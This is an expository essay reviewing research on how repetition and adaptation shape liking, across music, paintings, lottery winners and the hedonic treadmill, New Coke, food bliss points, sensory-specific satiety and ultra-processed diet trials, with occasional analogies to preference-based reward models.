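Madison and Schiölde tested how complexity and repetition affect people's liking for music. They chose 40 instrumental excerpts in popular styles, each about a minute long, that their listeners had never heard. Eight professional musicians rated the excerpts' complexity, so the listeners' own tastes could not affect the ratings. The listeners then heard every excerpt 28 times, about once a day for four weeks. Liking rose throughout at all four levels of complexity, even the simplest. The best predictor of liking was how much similar music a person had heard before.

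This is a serious problem for the prediction that people tire of simple items sooner. Perhaps 28 hearings were too few, but a simple excerpt in a familiar style should have started near or past the peak of Berlyne's curve. Madison and Schiölde noticed that declines in earlier experiments came mainly from unaccompanied melodies, synthetic sounds and repeats within a single session. The chorus of a favourite song, which people tired of after 20 plays, could be another case of repeats within a single session. The time between hearings, which Berlyne's curve leaves out, may therefore matter more than the number of hearings.

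At the other extreme, Chmiel and Schubert note in *Emptying rooms* that in a few studies of very unusual music, ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale despite repeated exposure. Such music might start so far to the right on the curve that nobody has yet heard it often enough for ratings to rise, or most people might never like it.

The two reviews from 2017 seem to disagree about an inverted U for sounds because they covered different evidence. Montoya and colleagues, who found none, looked at liking against the number of exposures, whereas Chmiel and Schubert also counted studies of complexity and one-sided results. For a piece of music heard once a day for a few weeks, the evidence favours a rise in liking, but we can conclude little from it about years of listening.

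### Two experiments with paintings

James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, suspected that mere exposure helps to keep famous paintings famous. He took 66 pictures that the painter Gustave Caillebotte had collected from his Impressionist friends, and paired each with a similar work by the same artist. To estimate how often people might have seen each picture, he and an assistant searched the university's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. A class of 112 students preferred the more widely reproduced picture 58% of the time. They probably were not just choosing pictures they remembered, since an earlier class had recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures. Children aged six to nine, who had seen far less Impressionist art, preferred the more widely reproduced picture 51% of the time.

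These results could still mean that publishers reproduce the better paintings and that adults can see which ones are better. To test this, Cutting changed how often students saw each painting. At the start of each of 21 lectures on perception, he showed about a dozen of the paintings for two seconds each, without comment. Over the course, the less familiar painting in each pair appeared four times, for eight seconds in total, and the better-known one appeared once. The 116 students who later chose between the paintings in 51 pairs did not favor the better-known ones, picking them 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier class that had not seen the slides.

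Cutting argued that quality cannot explain this shift, because showing a painting does not make it better. That is right, but he had closely matched the paintings in each pair by artist, period and subject. Exposure may influence which of two good Monets people prefer even if it cannot make a bad painting popular.

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues repeated the basic design with art they considered bad. They used landscapes by the English painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose glowing scenes sold very well, though critics dismissed them as kitsch. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, over 100 students took part. One group saw some paintings once and others four or five times during class, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated all the paintings.

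The students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly. The university reported that their liking for Millais's paintings rose, but Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, wrote only that it did not fall. They proposed as a rough test that a work is probably bad art if people like it less the more they see it.

The test ran into difficulty when the researchers chose paintings for a follow-up. They considered Armen Eloyan, whose crude style had led a critic to write about his "badness", but after a while they began to enjoy his pictures. They dropped him from the experiment because they thought bad art should have become less appealing. If researchers exclude every supposedly bad painter they come to like, the remaining painters will fit that rule whether or not it is true.

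Kinkade's decline could also have explanations other than quality. His paintings closely resemble one another, so a student who had seen several of them had seen the style many times, even if each picture had appeared only a few times. They are also easy to take in, and on Berlyne's theory repetition does little to increase liking for such things. Mrkva and Van Boven argue that exposure makes all evaluations more extreme, including negative ones, although this would more easily explain why liking failed to rise than why it fell. Because the experiment had only one painter on each side, it cannot separate these possibilities.

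### Does repetition reveal quality or create it?

If repetition only creates liking, the settled reaction is no better evidence of quality than the first one, and a developer could raise it for any output by showing that output more often. If repetition instead reveals quality, the settled reaction is better evidence, as Hume thought.

The results of the two painting experiments are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. In Cutting's classroom, repetition created a preference, since choices shifted toward whichever painting he showed more. In Leeds, it failed to do so for Kinkade, so people do not come to like everything they see often. Both results are possible if exposure makes people like most pictures more while also giving them time to notice what is in them. Finding more in a painting would then add to the effect of familiarity, but a viewer who finds nothing more may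 lose interest faster than familiarity can make up for.

The children in Cutting's study had no preference for the famous works, which counts against the view that quality is plain to see. Hume would have replied that they lacked practice. But adults get their practice from the same books and posters that supply the exposure, so comparing adults with children cannot separate the effects of practice and exposure. A cleaner experiment would have critics rank unknown paintings, then show viewers a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked set equally often over several months, without telling them about the ranking. If the difference in liking between the sets grew, repetition would have an effect beyond creating liking.

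### Martindale and the pressure for novelty

In *The Clockwork Muse* (1990), the psychologist Colin Martindale argued that audiences habituate to any style, so artists who want attention have to keep raising the arousal potential of their work. On his account, once readers were used to poets comparing women to roses, later generations of poets needed stranger comparisons, such as Paul Éluard's line that the earth is blue like an orange.

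Martindale thought that poets find such comparisons by thinking in a looser, more dreamlike way. New comparisons become harder to find the further poets go within the rules of one style. Eventually somebody changes the rules, which makes surprise easy again, and the dreamlike thinking subsides until the new style wears out too. The theory therefore predicts that arousal potential should rise steadily, while dreamlike content should rise as a style wears out and fall when a new one arrives.

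He tested both by computer. His samples of British poetry came from some 170 poets and ran from around 1300 to the mid-twentieth century. He measured arousal potential by combining several statistics on how varied and unpredictable the wording was. He measured dreamlike content with a dictionary that sorted words into categories, adding to the score for words about sensations and drifting and subtracting for words about order and logic. The variety of the wording rose over the whole period, and the dreamlike content moved in waves around a rising trend. He found similar patterns in French poetry.

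These measurements are more evidence than most theories of art history have, but there are several objections to them. English gained a huge number of words between 1300 and 1950, which would make poems more varied even if readers never got bored. Counting words also ignores metre, irony and most of what a line means. The waves support the theory only if critics can date the new styles independently, since otherwise any drop in dreamlike content can be counted as a change of style.

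Habituation also takes place within one person, so it does not by itself explain a trend that lasts for centuries. A reader born in 1800 has had no exposure to the poetry of 1500 until she reads it. The pressure would have to pass through the poets, who know their predecessors' work and want to differ from it. But rivalry among poets could produce the same rise even if no reader tired of anything.

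Popular music is also hard to explain with Martindale's theory. Madison and Schiölde cite research finding that it has become less complex and more uniform since the 1960s, with fewer kinds of pitch change and less varied timbre. Martindale could answer that he expected the pressure for novelty to be strongest where artists prize it and the general public has little influence. That is a fair defence for poetry, but it means the theory explains little about media whose makers seek the public's approval.

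### Underestimating the second time

People tend to enjoy repeating an experience more than they expect. Most assume that a repeat will bore them, just as Martindale's artists assume it will bore others. The psychologist Ed O'Brien tested this assumption in *Enjoy It Again* (2019), a set of seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, everyone went through a museum exhibit, a film or a video game once. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, and others did it again. The second group enjoyed the repeat more than the first group had predicted, even where enjoyment declined.

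O'Brien compared two possible reasons for this. People might overlook the pleasure of familiarity itself, or how much they had missed the first time. The evidence favoured the second, since the error was larger for complex material and depended on how many new things people discovered during the repeat. In Berlyne's terms, one viewing uses up less of a complex film's novelty than the viewer thinks.

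The mistake also affected people's choices. In two of the studies, participants gave something up to avoid a repeat that they would have enjoyed as much as the new alternative, or more. A company that counts such choices would overestimate how much novelty its audience would enjoy. However, the studies tested repeating something soon after the first time, so they don't show how people would feel about a thirtieth visit to the same exhibit.

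## Lottery winners and the hedonic treadmill

Lottery winners stay rich after the win, so studying them can show how far pleasure fades when its cause lasts, unlike a museum visit. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared this fading to the way people stop noticing a constant smell. They proposed that people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to a neutral mood, so someone who pursues happiness is on a "hedonic treadmill", making constant effort without becoming lastingly happier.

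### The 1978 study

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, interviewed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois state lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls from the same areas as the winners. Everyone rated from 0 to 5 how happy they were now, how happy they had been earlier (before the win or the accident) and how happy they expected to be in a couple of years. They also rated how much they enjoyed everyday activities such as eating breakfast.

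| Group | Earlier | Now | Expected | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The lottery winners were not significantly happier than the controls, and they got less pleasure from everyday activities. Brickman and his colleagues thought that the winners had grown used to the money, and that ordinary things like eating breakfast seemed dull compared with the memory of winning.

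The study became a standard citation for the claim that neither wealth nor paralysis has much lasting effect on happiness, but its results do not support the part about paralysis. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) calculated from the original data that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, which most psychologists would call a large difference. Many readers were surprised that the victims' average was above the middle of the scale, but their surprise shows only that people are bad at guessing how paralysed people feel.

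The lottery half had only 22 people in each group, so the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.3 standard deviations, and the study would probably have missed a real gain of half a standard deviation. Kim and Oswald (2019), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, note that 32% of the winners had no educational qualifications, compared with 18% of the controls, and that the analysis did not adjust for such differences. They also suspect that the winners who agreed to an interview were unusual.

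Each person in the study gave only one interview and had to recall their earlier happiness, a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. Winners who were as happy as their neighbours might have become happier and then returned to their earlier level, or they might never have become happier. To observe adaptation, researchers need ratings from the same people before and after the event.

### Weddings, layoffs and disability

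Panel studies provide such ratings by interviewing the same people every year. Richard Lucas and his colleagues used a large German panel to trace life satisfaction around several major events. People who married briefly became more satisfied and then, on average, returned to their earlier level. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost fully. People who had divorced or lost a job also reported long-lasting changes, and the effect of unemployment persisted even after people found work again.

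Studies of disability provide the clearest evidence against full adaptation. In two national panels, Lucas followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Those officially certified as fully disabled were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before and showed very little sign of recovery. *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) reports that three measures of wellbeing fell substantially among more than 3,500 Europeans when they first had difficulty with everyday tasks.

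People also varied a lot around these averages. Some were still happier many years after their wedding and others were still less happy, so the changes roughly cancelled out. People who had been less satisfied before they married gained more, perhaps because they had less company to begin with. Over 17 years, 24% of the German respondents became significantly more or less satisfied than they had been at the start.

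Researchers still disagree about whether people adapt fully to some events, such as marriage. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a later review by Diener that describes adaptation to marriage as complete, while *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites research that found lasting changes after marriage. People choose whom and when to marry, so the years just before a wedding may not be a fair baseline.

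### Lotteries again

Lottery wins avoid some of this trouble because chance decides who wins. But people who buy more tickets also spend more, even though they win more on average. Someone who wins $1,000 after spending $1,000 on tickets is no richer, and most researchers have known only the size of the prize. Kim and Oswald call the resulting underestimate of money's effect on happiness "lottery-ticket bias".

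To account for lottery spending, Kim and Oswald included questions about it, as well as about winnings, in a survey in Singapore. The 5,626 respondents were mostly aged 50 to 70, and those who played had spent an average of S$1,687 over the past year and won S$353. When Kim and Oswald left spending out of the analysis, winnings had no detectable relation to happiness or life satisfaction. When they included it, larger wins were associated with higher scores on both. People who had won more than S$10,000 were 0.66 points happier on a six-point scale than similar people who had won nothing, a difference of more than half a standard deviation.

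Few people in the survey had won that much, so this last figure is imprecise. An earlier Dutch study that also accounted for the number of tickets found no significant effect. The survey asked about wins in the past year, so it is better evidence of whether money pleases people than of how long the pleasure lasts.

A Swedish study followed people for longer. According to The Conversation's *EuroMillions jackpot*, more than 2,500 winners, who had won about $106,000 on average, were more satisfied with their lives than comparable people who had won little or nothing, and the difference lasted more than five years. But there was little evidence that they were happier day to day. In Britain, an early panel study found no benefit within a year of winning but better mental health after two years, the opposite of what the treadmill predicts.

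Regular payments have produced equally mixed results. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues gave low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years in a randomized trial, described in *Does Income Affect Health?* Recipients' stress fell a lot at first, but the improvement was short-lived, and after the first year their mental health was no better than the control group's. In *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), a randomized trial among Black women in Georgia, recipients still had less mental distress and better sleep than the comparison group after two years.

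The Swedish result matters when choosing a reaction-based target because the same people had adapted by one measure but not by another. Asking people how life is going encourages them to consider their bank balance, while asking about today's mood may not bring it to mind.

### A formula for adaptation

The simplest model of the treadmill comes from adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge everything against a level they have become used to. Let x be how good something is and r the person's reference level:

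felt reaction = x − r

new r = r + a × (x − r)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that r closes in each period. Suppose x is 10, r starts at 0, and a is 0.5. The first reaction is 10, and r moves to 5. The next reaction is 5, and r moves to 7.5. Later reactions are 2.5, 1.25 and so on toward zero, although x stays at 10. If x then drops back to 0, the person feels a loss of more than 9, even though they are back where they started.

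A signal like this reflects change, so no steady output can maximize it. A producer would have to supply 10, then 15, then 20, then 25 to keep the reaction at 10. Developers who keep updating a reward model with new judgments from an audience that adapts this way could cause a similar escalation.

Variation does not get around the limit either. Each reaction equals the next movement of r divided by a, so all the reactions over any stretch of time add up to:

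total reaction = (final r − starting r) / a

If x never exceeds 10, r cannot exceed 10 either, and the total cannot exceed 20, however long the outputs continue. The long-run average is zero for every possible sequence of outputs.

But a producer can still record good reactions by choosing when to measure them. If x alternates between 0 and 10, the reactions settle at about −6.7 on bad days and +6.7 on good ones. A company that asks for ratings only on good days will keep recording 6.7 and may conclude that its customers are delighted. Its ratings would fall if it made every day good.

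### Pleasure as a measuring instrument

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) explain why evolution would produce a reward signal that fades while its cause is still there. They treat happiness as a tool for ranking the actions open to a person, and assume that it has a limited range and that people cannot feel very small differences in it.

For example, suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 10 and people can only notice differences of a whole point. If the scale covers outcomes worth 0 to 1,000, one point corresponds to 100 units, and a person cannot feel the difference between outcomes worth 510 and 540. If the scale covers only 500 to 600, the same two outcomes are three points apart. But if the person's circumstances improve until every option is worth more than 700, all the options score 10 on the narrow scale, so the scale has to move up for the person to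 tell them apart.

In Rayo and Becker's model, the best scale for happiness has a reference point that shifts with new information about what the person can achieve. Habituation and comparison with peers are special cases of this, because a person's own past and other people's results are both evidence of what is possible. As the reference point shifts, happiness keeps returning to its long-term average.

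If the model is right, a person's felt reaction is good evidence about which of today's options is better, but poor evidence about whether life is better than it was ten years ago. Bradley-Terry scores are similarly limited because they also record only differences. The model shows that adaptation would be useful to a creature with such limits, but not that human adaptation evolved for this reason.

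### Simulated learners that habituate

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for a different advantage, faster learning. They simulated simple reinforcement learners, programs that estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and revise the estimates by trial and error. The researchers wanted the programs to collect as much real reward as possible, but they trained them on a modified version of it:

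training reward = w₁ × reward + w₂ × (reward − expected value) + w₃ × (reward − aspiration level)

The second term resembles x − r, because the expected value changes with experience. The third compares the reward with an aspiration level that the researchers set. They searched for the weights and aspiration levels that worked best in each environment.

In the main experiments, a program moved around a seven-by-seven grid and received a reward of 1 whenever it was on the square with food. In one version the food stayed put and the program could stay with it. In another, the program had to find its way back from a random square after each visit. In a third, the food moved every 1,250 steps. These are the average total rewards:

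| Environment | Reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Return from a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level helped because it made the reward for every empty square slightly negative. The program learned a negative value for the empty squares it had visited, so it tried unvisited ones, which still had a value of zero. The program trained on plain reward valued visited and unvisited squares equally, so it moved at random until it found the food.

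When the food moved, a program that had been collecting full reward was slow to leave the old square. In a simplified four-square version, its estimate for the food square would eventually approach 100, compared with about 1 for a program with both expectation and aspiration. The second program's estimate therefore fell below its estimates for other squares much sooner, and it moved on to them.

The same features did harm in other settings. If the aspiration level was too high, every outcome counted as bad and the program learned poorly. In a simplified version of a larger grid, where each visit to the food sent the program back to the start, a program with only an aspiration level began to avoid the food. It had learned such low values for the starting squares that it took detours to delay returning to them. Adding the expectation term prevented this, because the program's expectations for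 those squares fell so low that a reward of zero exceeded them.

Dubey and colleagues also used bandits, problems in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and is given only the reward for that arm. When ten arms were almost equally good, an aspiration level barely changed the real reward (4,786 against 4,792 without it) but kept the training reward low. When the arms' values drifted constantly, a fixed aspiration level gave the worst result and a steadily rising one gave the best, at 34,609 against 32,220 for plain reward. The best program's training reward kept falling, however, so anyone judging it by that measure would have thought it was getting worse.

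These results support comparison more than habituation. Most of the gains came from a fixed aspiration level, and expectation alone made little difference when the food did not move. The programs also explored crudely, by occasionally picking an action at random. In the bandit with stable, well-separated arms, a standard algorithm that deliberately tries uncertain options beat all of them. A shifting reference level may therefore be a simple fix for poor exploration that better learners would not need.

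### Partial adaptation and what slows it

The limit on reaction-based targets is strict only if people adapt completely. Data on disability and unemployment suggest that they often do not, as do comparisons between countries. Diener and colleagues report that a nation's level of wealth strongly predicts its wellbeing, while changes in wealth have inconsistent effects. If people adapted completely, we would expect nearly the opposite. Differences in how people answer surveys across countries could explain some of this result, though probably not all.

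A small change to the formula allows for partial adaptation:

felt reaction = x − k × r

Here k is the share of the reference level that is subtracted from the present output. With k at 0.8 and the other numbers as before, the reactions are 10, 6, 4 and 3, and they settle at 2. A better output now produces a higher settled reaction, so a producer can improve people's lives without escalating endlessly.

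The value of k varies between domains and between people. Suppose one item has x = 10 and k = 0.9, while another has x = 6 and k = 0.5. The first gets the stronger initial reaction, but the settled reactions are 1 and 3. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing roughly what k is for each, and k can't be estimated from first impressions.

Researchers have no agreed theory of what determines how far people adapt. Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler predicted that a circumstance keeps affecting people for as long as they notice it, and Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert added that people keep noticing what they cannot explain. Diener and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet tested such theories rigorously, and that they did not seem to explain some results, such as the lasting effect of losing a job on people who have found another.

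Galak and Redden sort the reasons enjoyment fades with repetition into three classes: feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflection on their own consumption. The last is the easiest to influence without changing the item. Kim (2023) found that how a producer structures an experience affects how quickly enjoyment declines, because the structure changes how much people believe they have had. The effect was smaller when people had an outside reference for the quantity.

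Memory can also speed up recovery. In *Variety Amnesia*, Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009) found that people who had tired of a song enjoyed it more later if they first recalled other music they had heard in the meantime. In *Collective Satiation*, Bhargave, Montgomery and Redden (2017) found that enjoyment declines faster when people share an experience. People may therefore tire of a service they use together with millions of others sooner than tests on people alone would suggest.

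## New Coke and foods engineered for liking

Before Coca-Cola changed its cola recipe in 1985, it ran taste tests with almost 200,000 people. Most preferred the new drink, but the company brought the old one back within three months. New Coke has become the standard example of a product that wins on first taste and then fails. It is less clear whether people's liking for it fell as they drank more.

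### What the taste tests measured

In the 1970s Pepsi began running advertisements in which people tried unlabelled samples of Coke and Pepsi and picked Pepsi, the sweeter one. Pepsi overtook Coke in supermarkets in 1977, and Coca-Cola's own blind tests confirmed that most people preferred the taste of Pepsi, so Coca-Cola developed a sweeter recipe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Coke Fans in a Fizz Over New Formula*, the company surveyed more than 190,000 consumers in 25 cities, and in a blind test they preferred the new Coke to the old by 55% to 45%. When tasters knew they were drinking Coke, 61% chose the new version.

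Chance cannot explain that lead, since the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points if each taster made one comparison. But the percentage measures how many people preferred a drink, not how strongly. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of only 0.2 points. The result would be the same if 90% of the tasters could not tell the drinks apart and picked at random, while the other 10% all preferred the new one.

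The tasters were also choosing between two drinks, whereas the launch would take one of them away. Ira Herbert, a Coca-Cola vice president, admitted to Time that the company had not made this clear enough to them. According to a summary of the case by the reference publisher EBSCO, about 12% of those who favoured Coke said in the research that they would be distressed if they could no longer get it. Some people at headquarters expected to lose half of this group and replace them with Pepsi drinkers. Counting preferences gives a slight liking for the new drink the same weight as a passionate attachment to the old one.

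Coca-Cola announced the change on 23 April 1985. By June its hotline was receiving 1,500 calls a day, up from 400 before the change, according to the company's history, *New Coke*. On 11 July the original recipe returned as Coca-Cola Classic.

### Why a winning drink failed

In *Blink* (2005), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularized the explanation that people like sweetness more in a sip than over a whole can, where it may become cloying. Some physiological evidence supports this. *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981) describes experiments in which people swallowed 50 grams of glucose, somewhat more than the sugar in a can of cola. Afterwards they found sugar solutions less pleasant, but not salt solutions.

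But Pepsi was sweet too, and it had overtaken Coke in supermarkets, where people buy cola to drink by the can or bottle. Coca-Cola had also tested a reformulated drink on 200 households of heavy soft-drink users. It sent each household two cases in ordinary Coke bottles, saying only that the contents had been "processed differently", and the families overwhelmingly approved. After New Coke launched, common complaints were that it was dull, watery and too much like Pepsi, whereas people who had tired of the sweetness would more likely have called it sickly.

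Another explanation is that the tests did not measure people's attachment to the original. Gay Mullins, who founded the protest group Old Cola Drinkers of America, preferred the new Coke in two blind tests and still wanted the old one back. Attachment to the brand name alone cannot explain this, because the name had raised the new drink's share in the tests from 55% to 61%. People seem to have cared about the original drink itself, or about losing the choice. One bottler told Time that customers had also complained when Coca-Cola introduced a larger bottle in the 1950s, insisting that the same drink tasted different. The company had kept selling the small bottle that time.

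Or perhaps a vocal minority shaped the public reaction. Time's *All Afizz Over the New Coke* reported in June that sales in May were 8% higher than a year earlier, although some of those sales were of old stock and the publicity had been enormous. According to the company, 120 million Americans had tried the new drink and 75% of them said they would buy it again. Even if the hotline had received 1,500 calls a day for all 79 days, that would have been only about one call for every thousand people who had tried the drink.

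The problem must have gone beyond the callers, though. The company's regular consumer surveys looked bad by late May and worse on 20 June, and sales over the Fourth of July weekend were flat. The angry minority may have influenced everyone else. Before the launch, the 10 to 12% of testers who hated the idea of a change had swayed others in group discussions. Once both drinks were on the shelves, Classic far outsold New Coke, whose market share fell to about 3%.

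In 1987 the Wall Street Journal surveyed 100 cola drinkers, and only two named New Coke as their favourite. When they tried it blind alongside Pepsi and Classic, it narrowly came first. The original tests had therefore probably judged the taste correctly, but people were also reacting to the drink's name, its history and the withdrawal of the old Coke. A month-long home trial would not have revealed the problem unless the company had also told people that the old Coke was going for good.

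### The bliss point

Food developers deliberately look for the bliss point, the amount of an ingredient, usually sugar, salt or fat, at which people like a food most. Adding sugar makes a drink more pleasant up to that point and less pleasant beyond it. To find the point, researchers have people rate the same food with different amounts of the ingredient. In *How sweet is too sweet?*, Čad, Tang and colleagues (2023) had Dutch consumers rate five foods, each at five levels of sweetness.

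Suppose that drinks with 4%, 8% and 12% sugar get average ratings of 5, 7 and 6 on a nine-point scale. The parabola through these points is:

liking = 7.04 − 0.094 × (sugar − 8.67)²

The bliss point is 8.67% sugar, though nobody in the test tasted a drink at that concentration. The curve is almost flat near the top, so a drink with 7% sugar would still score 6.78. Gaining the last quarter of a point takes almost a quarter more sugar. If a competitor's drink is on the same shelf, that gain may be worthwhile to the company, even if the extra sugar harms customers' teeth.

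The American market researcher Howard Moskowitz made his name by applying this method to many ingredients at once. Instead of improving one recipe step by step, he had people rate dozens of versions that varied systematically, fitted an equation to the ratings, and calculated the best combination. For sugar s and fat f, such an equation might be:

liking = a + b₁ × s + b₂ × f − c₁ × s² − c₂ × f² + d × s × f

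The last term allows the effect of each ingredient to depend on the amount of the other. For any given amount of fat, the best amount of sugar is (b₁ + d × f) / 2c₁, so if d is positive, a fattier product should also be sweeter. A developer who tested sugar and fat separately would miss this.

Bliss points vary between people. Children like higher concentrations of sugar than adults do, and their liking often doesn't peak within the range researchers test. In tests with mixtures of fat and sugar, people of normal weight preferred about 20% fat and less than 10% sugar, while obese people preferred more than 34% fat and less than 5% sugar.

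These differences make averages misleading. If half the customers like 6% sugar best and the other half like 12% best, and their curves have the same shape as the one above, average liking peaks at 9%, which each group likes about 0.8 points less than its favourite. Moskowitz's best-known success came from noticing such groups. While working on Prego pasta sauce, he found that many Americans wanted a chunky sauce, which hardly anyone was selling.

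The procedure resembles later preference training, with the fitted equation serving as the reward model. The judgments are just as brief, usually based on a few mouthfuls, and people's liking for a food changes even within a meal.

### Sensory-specific satiety

Sensory-specific satiety is the drop in liking for a food someone has just eaten, compared with foods they have not eaten. Barbara Rolls and her colleagues demonstrated it at Oxford with 32 students who came hungry for lunch. The students tasted eight foods, including chicken, chocolate, raisins and bread, and rated each one's taste from −2 to +2. Each student then ate one of the foods until satisfied and rated all eight again.

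Two minutes after the meal, the students' ratings had fallen by an average of 0.97 points for the food they had eaten and 0.27 for the foods they had not. After 20 minutes, the drops were 0.83 and 0.26. The pattern held for every food except roast beef, which the students continued to enjoy.

In a second experiment, 24 people ate a lunch of either sausages or cheese on crackers. Rolls and colleagues then gave them an unexpected second course. Those who got the same food again ate 1,394 kilojoules of it (about 330 kcal), while those who got the other food ate 2,937 (about 700 kcal). The more a person's liking for a food had fallen, the less of it they ate in the second course (correlation 0.68). After sausages, sweet foods tended to become slightly more appealing, but chicken became less appealing, so a similar flavour offers little variety.

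The body's need for energy can't explain most of this. Rolls told Hetherington (2020), in *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety*, that the effect also occurs with foods that contain little or no energy. Beliefs also appear to play a part, since the drop was largest in patients with anorexia nervosa, even though they had eaten little.

If the senses drive satiety, a stronger flavour should bring it on sooner. Weijzen concluded in *Dynamics of food choice and sensory specific satiety* that intense tastes promote satiety, as do small bites and sips. A flavour that stands out in a taste test may therefore be the one people tire of first over a whole plate. Manufacturers would then have a reason to avoid a single dominant flavour in products they want people to eat in quantity.

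They can also keep changing the flavour. *How sensory properties of foods affect human feeding behavior* reports that people ate 15% more when they were served cream cheese sandwiches in three flavours in succession (salt, curry, and lemon with saccharin) than when they got only their favourite. A company that asked customers which sandwich they liked best and sold only that one would sell less than one that offered all three.

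The effect on intake is less reliable than the effect on ratings. In *The time course of sensory-specific satiety*, Hetherington, Rolls and Burley (1989) again found the largest drop in liking two minutes after eating, but people ate about as much in a second course whether it was the same food or a different one. Liking for the most popular food, cheese on crackers, had partly recovered within the hour.

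### First ratings and later meals

Some foods become boring even when people eat them only once a week, though sensory-specific satiety would be a minor problem for a product bought weekly if people recovered from it within an hour. In *Effects of variety and repeated in-home consumption on product acceptance* (2000), Zandstra and colleagues had 105 people eat a meat sauce at home for dinner once a week for ten weeks. Forty-five always got the same flavour, 30 got one of three flavours at random, and 30 chose among the three each time.

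Boredom rose substantially and ratings fell. Ratings fell most for people who always ate the same flavour and least for those who could choose, and the first group also ate less than the second. People who ate macaroni and cheese weekly for five weeks had not tired of it in this way, so either the extra weeks matter or people tire of some foods faster than others. A single tasting of the sauce could not have distinguished between the three groups, because they differed in the sequence of dinners that followed.

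People's first rating of a food may also not predict how much of it they eat later. In *Short- and long-term effects of changes in pleasantness on food intake* (2000), students ate bread for lunch on five days. On the first day, those with the least pleasant bread ate less than the others. By the fifth day they ate about as much as the others, although they still rated the bread's taste as low as before.

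Hetherington, Bell and Rolls (2000), in *Effects of repeat consumption on pleasantness, preference and intake*, found nearly the opposite for chocolate. People who ate it repeatedly liked it less and ate it less often outside the laboratory, but they ate as much as before when the experimenters served it. French fries showed no such decline. The drop in liking within each session stayed about the same throughout, so it did not predict the longer-term decline in liking for chocolate.

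The sensory scientist Egon Peter Köster spent much of his career warning companies about first tastings. In *The relevance of initial hedonic judgements*, Lévy and Köster (1999) questioned the liking ratings that food companies commonly use to decide whether to launch a product. They asked people to rate products and then immediately choose between them. For three soft drinks, they also alternated laboratory tests with periods in which each group drank one of the three at home. This separates ratings that don't match a person's immediate choice from ratings that match it but don't match later choices.

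A study of food preferences in eastern and western Germany found that preferences changed for about half of the products as people became familiar with them, according to the European Sensory Network's *Stability and Changes in Food Liking*. Köster concluded that a new food which people have usually sampled only once has a 50% chance of success. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because some preferences may have changed for the better, and a food can lose some of its appeal and still sell well. But a company that relies on first preferences takes a large risk if half of them are unstable.

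### Ultra-processed food and the role of liking

Critics of the food industry often argue that engineered foods make people overeat because they taste too good. Barrett's claim that sweets are supernormal stimuli is one such argument. Controlled trials of ultra-processed foods can partly test the argument. These foods are industrial products that combine extracts of ordinary foods with additives, and include many breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced breads.

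In 2019 Kevin Hall and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published the best-known trial of ultra-processed food. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* describes how twenty adults lived in a research ward for 28 days. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers matched the diets for the calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt on offer and let people eat as much as they liked.

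*Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, with a standard error of 106. The extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat, not protein. Participants gained 0.9 kg in the two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg in the two weeks on the unprocessed diet.

Yet they rated the two diets as equally pleasant. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* treats this as evidence against the theory that such foods have their effect because they are unnaturally appealing, and suggests instead that people eat them faster and get more energy from each mouthful. The researchers had matched the diets' energy density only when drinks were counted, and the solid food in the ultra-processed diet was more energy-dense. Twenty people are too few to rule out a small difference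 in liking, but that would hardly explain a difference of 500 kcal a day.

The UPDATE trial tested people in their own homes. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) recruited 55 overweight or obese adults in England who already got at least half of their energy from ultra-processed food. The researchers delivered all their food for eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight weeks on a minimally processed one, with a four-week break between them. Both diets followed British healthy-eating guidelines and supplied about 4,000 kcal a day, far more than most people would eat.

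| | Minimally processed diet | Ultra-processed diet |
|---|---|---|
| Change in weight after 8 weeks | −2.06% | −1.05% |
| Change in reported intake from usual diet (kcal a day) | −504 | −290 |
| People who withdrew during the diet | 10 | 0 |

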